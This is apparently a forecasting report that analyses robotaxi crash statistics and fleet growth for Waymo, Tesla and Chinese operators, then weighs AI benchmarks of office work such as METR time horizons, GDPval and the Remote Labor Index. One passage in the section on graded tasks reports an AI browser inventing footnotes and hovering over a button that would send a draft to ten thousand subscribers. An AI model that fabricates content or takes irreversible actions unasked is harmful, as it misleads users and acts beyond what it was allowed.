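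The best-known crash figures for Tesla's supervised robotaxis show how easily comparisons with human drivers go wrong. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs compares nine Tesla crashes in about 500,000 miles with a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. But the human rate counts each crash once, though most involve two vehicles. Counted per vehicle, as Tesla's crashes are, it is about one per 300,000 miles. Tesla's count also comes from federal reports, which include scrapes that nobody would report to the police. IIHS judged only 22 percent of the incidents in such reports to be police-reportable. If that share held for Tesla, its cars would be crashing about as often as human drivers, which is less alarming than the headline but unimpressive for cars with a safety monitor aboard. The share may be higher, since regulators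 raised the federal reporting threshold in 2025.

### Rare failures and school buses

Each further halving of the failure rate tends to take more work than the one before, because engineers fix the most common faults first and the ones left are rarer and more varied. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. At that pace, a fault that appears once per million miles turns up about 33 times a quarter, giving engineers plenty of examples to study. A fault that appears once per 100 million miles turns up about every nine months. By the statistical rule of three, the company would then have to drive 300 million miles without a repeat to be confident that a repair had brought the rate down, which would take more than two years. Simulation and staged tests can shorten this, but only for situations that someone has thought of.

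Waymo has had trouble fixing how its cars behave around school buses, even though school buses are not especially rare. American drivers must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did stop, but sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its signals, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo installed new software by mid-November 2025 and filed the recall in December, but bus cameras in Austin kept recording violations. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January, Austin's school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented nine.

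Remote assistance can introduce human error. The National Transportation Safety Board examined a case in Austin on January 12 in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

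In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had fully installed the software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Neither the query nor the safety board's investigation has established a cause yet.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo responds that no collision occurred and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo may well be better than human drivers here, but nobody can tell without knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Because there were no collisions, the violations also do not appear in crash statistics. And because every car runs much the same software, a fault of this kind affects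 the whole fleet at once, while human drivers make their mistakes separately.

A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 raises a similar issue about benchmarks. A child ran into the road near an elementary school, and a Waymo car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, causing minor injuries. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at 14 miles per hour. But the model covers only the time after the child appeared, and NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been more cautious before then, given that it was near a school at drop-off time.

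### Why disengagement counts mislead

Before there were enough driverless miles to study, people often ranked companies by disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Companies testing in California reported them each year. The number depends heavily on things other than safety. A firm will have fewer disengagements if it tests on quiet suburban roads instead of downtown, and more if it tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. Most takeovers happen in situations that would not have led to a crash. Ranking firms this way also gives them a reason to intervene less, which could make testing more dangerous.

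A better method is to simulate what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did this for 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them supervised, and listed every simulated collision alongside the real ones. The Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle in only one case, a simulated one in which the other vehicle had cut in and braked at once. The simulated results still depend on the company's assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. Now that crash records exist for hundreds of millions of driverless miles, disengagements deserve little weight in a forecast.

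### What a forecaster should watch

Waymo's record shows that safe driverless service is possible, but not that a rival with different sensors and software has achieved it. Data on driverless miles is therefore most useful when it comes from other companies. If Tesla or another company published data on tens of millions of driverless miles with similarly few injuries, forecasts that depend on several large operators would become considerably more plausible.

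Severe crashes per million miles are a better measure of safety than total collisions. In 41 percent of the crashes Waymo reports, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. According to Hubbard's figures, collisions of all kinds in California fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters of 2026, but that drop could have happened without any change in the risk of death.

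The most important facts about a recall are whether the fault appeared in familiar or new conditions and how long the repair kept cars off the road. Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned faster roads. Its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). They also sometimes failed to recognize freeway construction zones, according to a later report (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. A forecast of expansion onto new kinds of road should allow for several interruptions of that length.

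Evidence about safety in a new city accumulates slowly. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Average human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance, but they would have none about 15 percent of the time. At typical urban crash rates, Waymo would need to drive around 15 million miles without a serious-injury crash before we could be confident that its vehicles are no worse than the average human driver in that city. Crashes that cause any injury can provide an initial estimate after one or two million miles because they are more common.

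Snow will be a harder test. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon start driverless operations in Denver, at first only for employees. Crash rates alone will not show how well the cars handle snow, because a company can keep its rate low by parking the fleet whenever it snows. The number of winter days on which the service runs will be just as important.

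## Projecting the growth of driverless services

By late October 2026, Waymo was running robotaxis in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as "up next", according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Herger counts at least 3,800 cars in the fleet, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The obvious projection method, which assumes a constant doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double), worked badly for Waymo in 2026.

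### Waymo's doubling time

In March 2026 Waymo announced that it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, up from 50,000 in May 2024, as Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports. Tenfold growth takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 doublings, and the period was 22 months long, so

doubling time = 22 / 3.32 ≈ 6.6 months.

Six more months at that pace would have brought Waymo to 500,000 × 2^(6/6.6) ≈ 940,000 rides a week in September.

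However, growth was slower than this average in the second half of the period. Waymo reported 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, halfway through the period. Its weekly rides had grown fivefold in the first 11 months, doubling every 4.7 months, but only doubled in the next 11. A forecaster who used only the second half would have projected about 730,000 rides a week for September.

Waymo's ride total for that month is uncertain. It gave 500,000 rides a week if its last announced figure still held. Herger estimates 4 million a month, or about 930,000 a week, which would put Waymo almost exactly on the old trend. California's official count of about 357,000 rides a week in September helps to decide between the two figures. California would account for 71 percent of Waymo's rides if the lower figure were right and 38 percent if the higher one were.

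Mileage gives one estimate of California's true share of Waymo's rides. From Hubbard's figures, Waymo drove about 28 million miles in California in the second quarter of 2026. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives 50.7 million driverless miles for Waymo as a whole, so California had about 56 percent. The state also has about 56 percent of the cars on Herger's list. Dividing California's 357,000 weekly rides by 0.56 gives about 640,000 rides a week nationwide.

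An estimate based on Waymo's own announcement is lower. California's rides peaked at 330,400 a week in April, soon after the company announced 500,000 for the whole country, which suggests that California accounted for about two-thirds of rides. At that share, the September total would have been 540,000. The actual total was probably between 540,000 and 640,000.

Herger's estimate is too high because it starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, then scales up on the grounds that the area has just under a third of the fleet. But all of California recorded about 1.4 million rides in a good month last spring. If the Bay Area's cars had provided that many, each would have averaged 39 rides a day, while the state's average in September was about 24.

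Waymo's rides therefore grew by between 8 and 28 percent in the six months after March, whereas the old trend implied 88 percent. Some of the shortfall was probably temporary. Around the time of the freeway pause, Waymo's Californian rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August before rising by 24 percent in September. Comparing September with a year earlier avoids most of this disturbance and gives growth of 50 percent, or a doubling time of about 20 months. California is Waymo's most mature market, so newer cities may well grow faster, but they are still small.

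In February Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, expected more than a million paid rides by the end of the year, according to World Journal's *Waymo預估：年底付費搭乘次數可望逾百萬*. She must have meant rides per week, since the company already gave far more than a million a year. Waymo will probably miss the target, because it would have to add at least 360,000 weekly rides to September's level in three months, as many as it gives in all of California.

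### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla runs some robotaxis with a safety driver and some without, and this forecast counts only the miles driven without one. Tesla reported 3.1 million such miles for January 22 to October 18, 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). About two-thirds were in Austin and the rest in Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami. The total excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla must still keep a safety driver at the wheel.

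Tesla's Robotaxi service is growing very fast, but its growth rate is of almost no use for forecasting, because a service that has just started can grow at almost any rate for a few months. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) gives a running total of 380,000 driverless miles in late July and more than a million by September 3. The total grew eightfold in about 12 weeks, doubling every four. Another year at that pace would bring it to 25 billion miles, more than 90 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven since 2020.

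Companies' supporters also tend to pick the comparison that flatters them. In Austin, Tesla's cars covered 438,000 driverless miles in one week in October, while Waymo's averaged 406,000 a week from April to June. Elon Musk declared that it "was never a real contest", but Lambert points out that this compares Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's average. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, while Tesla covered 558,000 in its best week.

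On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving. It probably does, because to add 6.9 million driverless miles in the six and a half weeks after October 18, Tesla would have had to raise its weekly mileage by about 18 percent every week, almost tripling it. Such growth is possible, since its Austin mileage had just risen by 30 percent in a week, but forecasters should wait for separate figures for driverless and supervised miles before using the total.

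### Chinese robotaxis

Three Chinese companies operate on a scale comparable to Waymo's, though they report different figures. Pony AI's third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), report a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis on September 30. The company aims to have 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. WeRide's fleet had grown by 26 percent in a quarter, a rate that would double it in nine months.

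Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October. Baidu (2026) reports 34 million "autonomous kilometers" for the third quarter, or about 1.6 million miles a week. Like Tesla's 10 million miles, this total may include supervised driving. Baidu's only figure for fully driverless rides is a growth rate for Shenzhen, where they rose by about 170 percent in a quarter.

| | Latest measure of activity | Robotaxis | Places |
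|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | 540,000–640,000 rides a week (estimate for September) | at least 3,800 | 15 US cities |
| **Tesla** | 558,000 driverless miles in its best week to mid-October | more than 1,300, by a crowd-sourced count | driverless in six cities in Texas and Florida |
| **Baidu** | 1.6 million miles a week, perhaps partly supervised | not stated | 30 cities worldwide |
| **Pony AI** | $17.8 million in robotaxi revenue in the third quarter | 2,768 | China, with early service in Europe |
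| **WeRide** | 21 rides a day per car in China | more than 2,300 | China, the Middle East and Europe |

Fleet counts are the easiest figures to compare across countries, but they count idle cars the same as busy ones. Revenue figures can also mislead, because Pony AI's include sales of robotaxis to its partners as well as fares.

### Driverless trucks

Trucks are at an earlier stage. Pony AI earned $18.0 million from its truck business in the third quarter, slightly more than from robotaxis and 76 percent more than a year before, but most of this came from hauling freight, which it can do with a person in the cab. Pony AI describes only its new light truck as fully driverless. That truck has just gone into production, and the first ones are going to logistics customers in China's largest cities. The company's heavy trucks are arriving at a port in Shenzhen and in nearby Jiangmen, where it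 plans regular commercial service.

A forecast for trucks should therefore use freight miles driven with nobody in the cab, not the robotaxi growth rate. Forecasters cannot project a trend until companies have published that mileage for several quarters in a row.

### Mayland's forecast

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who tested the wording of the LEAP question on ride-hailing, told the Forecasting Research Institute how he answered it. He started from the question's figure for late 2024, when driverless vehicles made 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips. He read about Waymo's history and how quickly other technologies had spread, and concluded that robotaxis were probably near the start of the steep part of the S-curve. A Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's figures suggested that rides were doubling every year. Doubling the 0.27 percent share each year gives 2.2 percent in 2027 and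 17.3 percent in 2030.

Mayland then carried out a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He thought the most likely reason for guessing too low was that regulators had been permissive and Musk had managed to "flip a switch" that turned many existing Teslas into driverless taxis. An accident might instead have led to a regulatory backlash, making his forecast too high. Mayland thought that even one year without growth would change the result dramatically, as the table shows for a flat 2028.

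| Driverless share of US ride-hailing | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 0.27% | 0.54% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 17.3% |
| No growth in 2028 | 0.27% | 0.54% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 8.6% |

A single flat year halves the figure for 2030, and it does so whichever year it is.

The median LEAP expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027, more than three times Mayland's figure. Mayland suspected that the experts saw AI improving quickly and assumed that driverless vehicles would spread at a similar pace. He compared capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because a company has to expand city by city, under new rules each time. He also wondered whether the most optimistic forecasters had accounted for the factories and capital their projections would require.

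Both imagined failures have since happened in a mild form. A software fault, not a backlash, caused the freeway pause, which helped cut Waymo's California rides by 3 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. Tesla started driverless service with its own fleet, but its customers' existing cars still need a supervising driver.

### Updating the forecast to late 2026

Waymo's estimated rides in September were between 0.57 and 0.67 percent of American ride-hailing, if the total is still 13.6 million rides a day. If Tesla gives as many rides per driverless mile as Waymo does in California, it gave about 70,000 rides in its best week, or 0.07 percent of the total. Together the two companies had about 0.7 percent.

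This is lower than the 1.1 percent that Mayland's doubling gives for 2026 because Mayland used the wrong starting date. The 0.27 percent baseline describes April 2025. Yearly doubling from then gives 0.71 percent in September 2026, so Mayland's growth rate has been almost exactly right.

Correcting that date lowers the projections. Averaging over the year lowers them further. The question covers all trips in a calendar year, and a share that doubles every year is well below its December level for most of the year. The next table starts from 0.7 percent in September 2026 and shows the average share for each year. As in the earlier S-curve example, the growth applies to the ratio of driverless rides to all other rides.

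| Yearly growth from September 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, as in California | 1.0% | 3% |
| Doubling, with one flat year after 2027 | 1.2% | 5% |
| Doubling | 1.2% | 9% |
| Tripling | 1.7% | 31% |

Yearly doubling is a sensible central case. It is faster than Waymo's recent growth in California, but new cities and Tesla should make up some of the difference. At that rate, driverless services would provide about 9 percent of ride-hailing in 2030, roughly half of Mayland's figure. Anything from 3 to 30 percent is reasonably possible.

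The experts' median forecast for 2027, an average of 7.3 percent of all trips over the year, is now almost certainly too high. Driverless services would have to grow about tenfold in the nine or ten months from September 2026 to the middle of 2027 to reach it. Their median for 2030, a fifth of all trips, is much more plausible. Services would have to double about every nine months, which is slower than Waymo grew between 2024 and early 2026 and about as fast as WeRide's fleet is growing now.

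### Cars and money

At 24 rides per car per day, serving 9 percent of American ride-hailing would take about 50,000 robotaxis, and serving 20 percent would take about 113,000. Waymo's fleet grew from around 3,000 in December 2025 to at least 3,800 in September, a yearly rate of a little under 40 percent. If the fleet keeps growing at that rate, rides can double every year only if each car gives many more rides a day. Waymo's cars were already giving about 24 rides a day in March, and the September estimates imply between 20 and 24. The highest one-day total for any of WeRide's cars in China was 33. Rides per car may still have some room to rise, but not enough to double several times, so total rides will soon have to grow at about the same rate as the fleet.

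Waymo is putting its newest driving system into two vehicles, the Ojai from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and Hyundai's Ioniq 5. American tariffs on Chinese-made vehicles affect the Ojai's cost, and a change in trade policy could delay deliveries at short notice. Having Hyundai as a second supplier reduces this risk. Tesla builds its Cybercab in Texas and is offering it to private buyers at $29,990, so neither tariffs on finished cars nor the car's price should slow its rollout much.

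Waymo can probably afford the cars. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Assuming an equipped robotaxi costs $100,000, the loan alone would buy 50,000. The running losses are a bigger concern. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Those figures include other businesses, and much of Waymo's share of the loss presumably comes from engineering and expansion into new cities rather than from operating rides. Even so, Waymo's growth depends on investors who are willing to wait for profits.

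The Chinese companies have less money but may be closer to covering the cost of each ride. WeRide says its robotaxis in Guangzhou now have positive unit economics, which normally means each car earns more than it costs to run, excluding research and head office costs. Pony AI pays about 40 percent as much to insure one of its newest robotaxis as it would to insure a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. It used up $78 million in the third quarter and had $1.15 billion left, enough for almost four years at that rate. Raising more could be hard, since its shares had fallen about 72 percent over the year by mid-November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026).

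Low fares in China limit what a robotaxi can earn there. More than 90 percent of WeRide's robotaxi revenue came from abroad, although most of its cars appear to be in China. Pony AI says it is focusing its European expansion on places with high fares. A projection of the fleet in China should allow for companies sending some of their new cars abroad.

### Empty miles

Waymo's empty miles in California raise the cost of every ride. Its cars drove about 6.7 miles per ride in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.2 in the third, when the passenger was aboard for 4.25 of those miles. If a robotaxi cost a dollar a mile to run, the average cost of a ride would have risen from $6.70 to $8.20 in three months, though rides also got slightly longer. Remote assistance adds to the cost, because Waymo's cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, with or without a passenger.

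Hubbard offers several possible explanations. Waymo may have been sending cars into areas where it plans to open, or spreading them inefficiently while freeway access came back. Either would be temporary. The more worrying possibility is that the fleet has outgrown demand, since Waymo kept adding cars over the summer while rides fell. In that case, adding cars would add empty miles but few rides, unless Waymo also cut fares or opened new areas. The fourth-quarter data should help show which explanation is right. If rides hold at September's level and the empty share falls back toward 41 percent, the fleet is probably not too large.

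### Mapping and permits

Waymo can map some cities and begin paid service within a few months, according to World Journal, but it expects to move more slowly where the city or state has no rules for robotaxis. It also no longer has to expand one city at a time. In September, it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on the same day.

Permission to operate in a larger area does not guarantee more service, so permitted area is a poor measure of growth. After California's regulator approved a larger territory in August, the area covered by Waymo's filings grew in one quarter from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. Waymo said it would enter the new territory gradually, and its rides fell that quarter.

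### Robotaxi forecasts by the World Economic Forum and Morgan Stanley

The World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2025 that large robotaxi deployments would stay limited to selected cities. That still looks right. If "large" means at least a thousand cars, San Francisco is the only American city that clearly qualifies, with Los Angeles close behind. But many more cities have a small service than in early 2025. Waymo served ten cities in March 2026, seven of them added within the previous year, and most of the places on Herger's list have 200 cars or fewer. The number of cities with a robotaxi service is therefore a poor measure of how much driving robotaxis do.

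Morgan Stanley has estimated that China's robotaxi fleet could reach a million by 2035, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Pony AI and WeRide together have about 5,000 robotaxis, some of them abroad. If Baidu and smaller companies bring China's total to about 10,000, the fleet would need to double every 16 months for nine years to reach a million. It is growing faster than that now, but few industries grow that fast for so long. If each vehicle gave 21 rides a day, as WeRide's do, a million robotaxis would give 21 million rides a day, well over the number of ride-hailing trips that Americans take daily.

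### Private cars

Robotaxis can spread through a city in a few years because one company decides how many to run, but private cars are replaced much more slowly. Suppose again that cars last 16 years and that sales are steady. If every new car were driverless from tomorrow, a sixteenth of the cars on the road would be replaced each year, and half would be driverless after eight years. In reality, some cars are scrapped young, including driverless ones, while others last for decades. If owners instead scrapped a random sixteenth of all cars each year, it would take almost 11 years for half to be driverless.

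Driverless cars would account for half of all miles a little sooner, because people drive new cars more than old ones. If a car's yearly mileage fell steadily to half its original level by age 16, this would take 6.7 years instead of eight.

Goldman Sachs expected Level 4 cars to reach 2.5 percent of new vehicle sales by 2030. With some 90 million vehicles sold worldwide each year, that would mean more than 2 million Level 4 cars in one year. Waymo, Tesla, Pony AI and WeRide together have only about 10,000 robotaxis. Robotaxi companies are very unlikely to buy 2 million by 2030, so the forecast depends on carmakers selling driverless cars to the public.

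Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab, with a compulsory subscription of $299 a month and the first deliveries due in December, mostly around Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In 2023, S&P Global Mobility expected parking features to be among the first Level 4 functions in private cars, but that forecast may already be out of date. The Cybercab has only two seats and, without a steering wheel, can't be used outside its operating domain, which makes it hard to sell as a household's only car. Tesla expects to keep most Cybercabs for its own robotaxi service.

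Even if Goldman Sachs is right about 2030, driverless cars are a long way from making up half of all cars. If the ratio of driverless to other new cars doubled every year after that, driverless cars would pass half of new sales in 2036. They would make up half of the cars on the road in late 2043, assuming cars last 16 years. Doubling every year would be extraordinarily fast for something as expensive as a car.

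## Measuring how much routine office work AI can do

Researchers can compare the crash records of robotaxis and human drivers, but nobody keeps similar records of how often clerks and AI systems settle claims correctly. Forecasters therefore rely on tests in which AI does samples of office work. The results in 2026 look contradictory. AI can finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a week, but the best system tested on freelance projects failed five out of six. Neither sample contains much routine office work, so forecasters have to judge how far each result applies to a workplace such as a claims office.

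### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces this measure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR plots the AI's success rate against the human times and fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100 percent for very short tasks toward zero for very long ones. The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

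In a simple case, the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

P(t) = h / (h + t).

An AI with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would succeed on 80 percent of three-hour tasks, 90 percent of tasks that take an hour and 20 minutes, and 99 percent of tasks that take about seven minutes. An insurer would probably care most about the 99 percent horizon, but METR does not report one. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

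An AI's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This helps employers, who could give an AI only the kinds of task it reliably gets right.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR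 with few that could show its limits. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

The 80 percent horizon is shorter and more useful for judging office work. The best value was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey about it. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. METR publishes a result when it finishes testing a model, so a jump over 18 days can reflect months of progress.

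On November 20, METR replaced the chart with a harder set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The work week is presumably a 50 percent horizon. If the 80 percent horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it is now around 10 or 11 hours. That estimate is rough, partly because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Even in the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times.

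### Why software tasks may not stand for clerical ones

Like routine office work, METR's original tasks have clear instructions and checkable results. AI does much worse without such checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This failure hardly affects forecasts about bookkeeping, though it matters for forecasts about AI research.

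Other differences make clerical work harder for AI than METR's tasks. The tasks come with all the information needed to solve them, while a claims clerk also relies on knowing which garages inflate their bills and which colleague to ask about an odd policy. METR's two-hour tasks are those a new hire could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the job may be much faster. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake and that none involves dealing with anyone else. A clerk who pays the wrong person cannot simply try again, and much of the work is getting people to send documents.

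Clerks also use programs designed for a person with a screen and a mouse. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to this kind of computer use and to self-driving. METR's horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). If that gap still held in May, when the 80 percent horizon for software was 3 hours 6 minutes, the horizon for visual computer use would have been two to five minutes. Horizons for computer use were doubling about twice a year, so at that rate they would take around three years to reach the current level for software. An employer can avoid some of this delay by connecting the AI directly to its database, much as a robotaxi company chooses streets that suit its cars.

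AI also does worse on real work than on METR's tasks, even at the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents succeeded without help 23 percent of the time in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks, after allowing for unclear requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes on Google's. Extrapolating from METR's tasks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

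However, these averages cover kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them, and 25 percent in writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring sounds the most like routine office work. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter, but the comparison suggests that AI could take over the routine parts of a job well before it can manage the average task.

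### Graded professional tasks

OpenAI built a test called GDPval to cover more of the economy. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and hundreds of experts helped create them. An AI and a professional each do the same task, such as writing a report or making a spreadsheet, and another expert compares the results without knowing which is which. The AI reaches parity with professionals if it wins 50 percent of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

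Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on the test and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better. OpenAI now appears to use an internal second version of the test. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists it among the launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Suppose an AI and a clerk each write settlement letters for the same 100 insurance cases. The AI's letter is better in 60 cases, slightly worse in 37, and offers the wrong amount in three. Its win rate would be 60 percent, but the insurer would still need someone to read all 100 letters to catch the three errors.

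Anson Ho, the Epoch AI researcher who wrote the February article, objects that a test has to use clean, self-contained tasks if researchers are to run it quickly and frequently. Ho also argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of automation, because AI reached parity on it while AI's economic effects remained small. The second argument is rather weak, because adoption usually lags behind capability.

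Ho's own trials are better evidence. In one, AI had to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This usually takes Ho about two hours and consists almost entirely of tedious steps in a known order. Claude, working through a browser, struggled even to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. So in early 2026, AI could match experts on a polished report but still fail at the clerical work of publishing one. Ho gave AI a 10 percent chance of doing the whole publishing job unaided by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by about mid-2028.

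### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

The broadest test is MIT's *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). It uses 12,078 written examples of 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of what each occupation does. Each example went to five of 41 AI models. People with experience in the relevant job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

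Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 percent scored 9, meaning the work was better than an average employee's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

In the MIT data, a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, whereas METR's success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. Because the MIT curve is so flat, a slight improvement in the success rate greatly lengthens the time horizon. The horizon doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's trend, but each doubling adds only about two percentage points to the success rate on a given task, and the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. An insurer has the same 20-minute claims to process every year, so the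 failure rate is a better guide than the time horizon to when AI could take them over.

If recent progress continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They consider this a fast scenario, since growth in computing power may slow. Many employers would need even higher rates. At the MIT pace, cutting failures from 30 percent in late 2025 to 1 percent would take almost five halvings, which would last until sometime between 2036 and 2039. OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress. Failures on its two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, a halving time of about 14 months. At that pace, failures would reach 1 percent around 2031. The difference between these dates is a fair measure of the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do work that needs high accuracy.

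The MIT success rates probably overstate AI's ability somewhat. The researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. The models also worked from a written prompt that contained the necessary facts, while a claims clerk has to find the policy first and record the payment afterward. A rater who sees only the answer may also miss an error that would emerge when someone used it.

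### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on entire paid jobs. They collected 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, along with the work the freelancers produced. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the median project at 11.5 hours and $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

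In October 2025, the best AI completed 2.5 percent of the freelance jobs it was tested on. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The evaluators had scored only 218 of the test's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if it had failed all the others, its rate would be 14.6 percent. Scale Labs lists it at 15.8 percent. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

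Some of the increase may come from giving the models more tools and resources rather than from better models. At the launch, each AI could spend up to $30 per project. The later tests gave the models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time and a second AI that criticized drafts the way a demanding client would. An employer could set up its AI in the same way, so the source of the increase matters little to a forecaster, except that the rate may not keep rising as fast.

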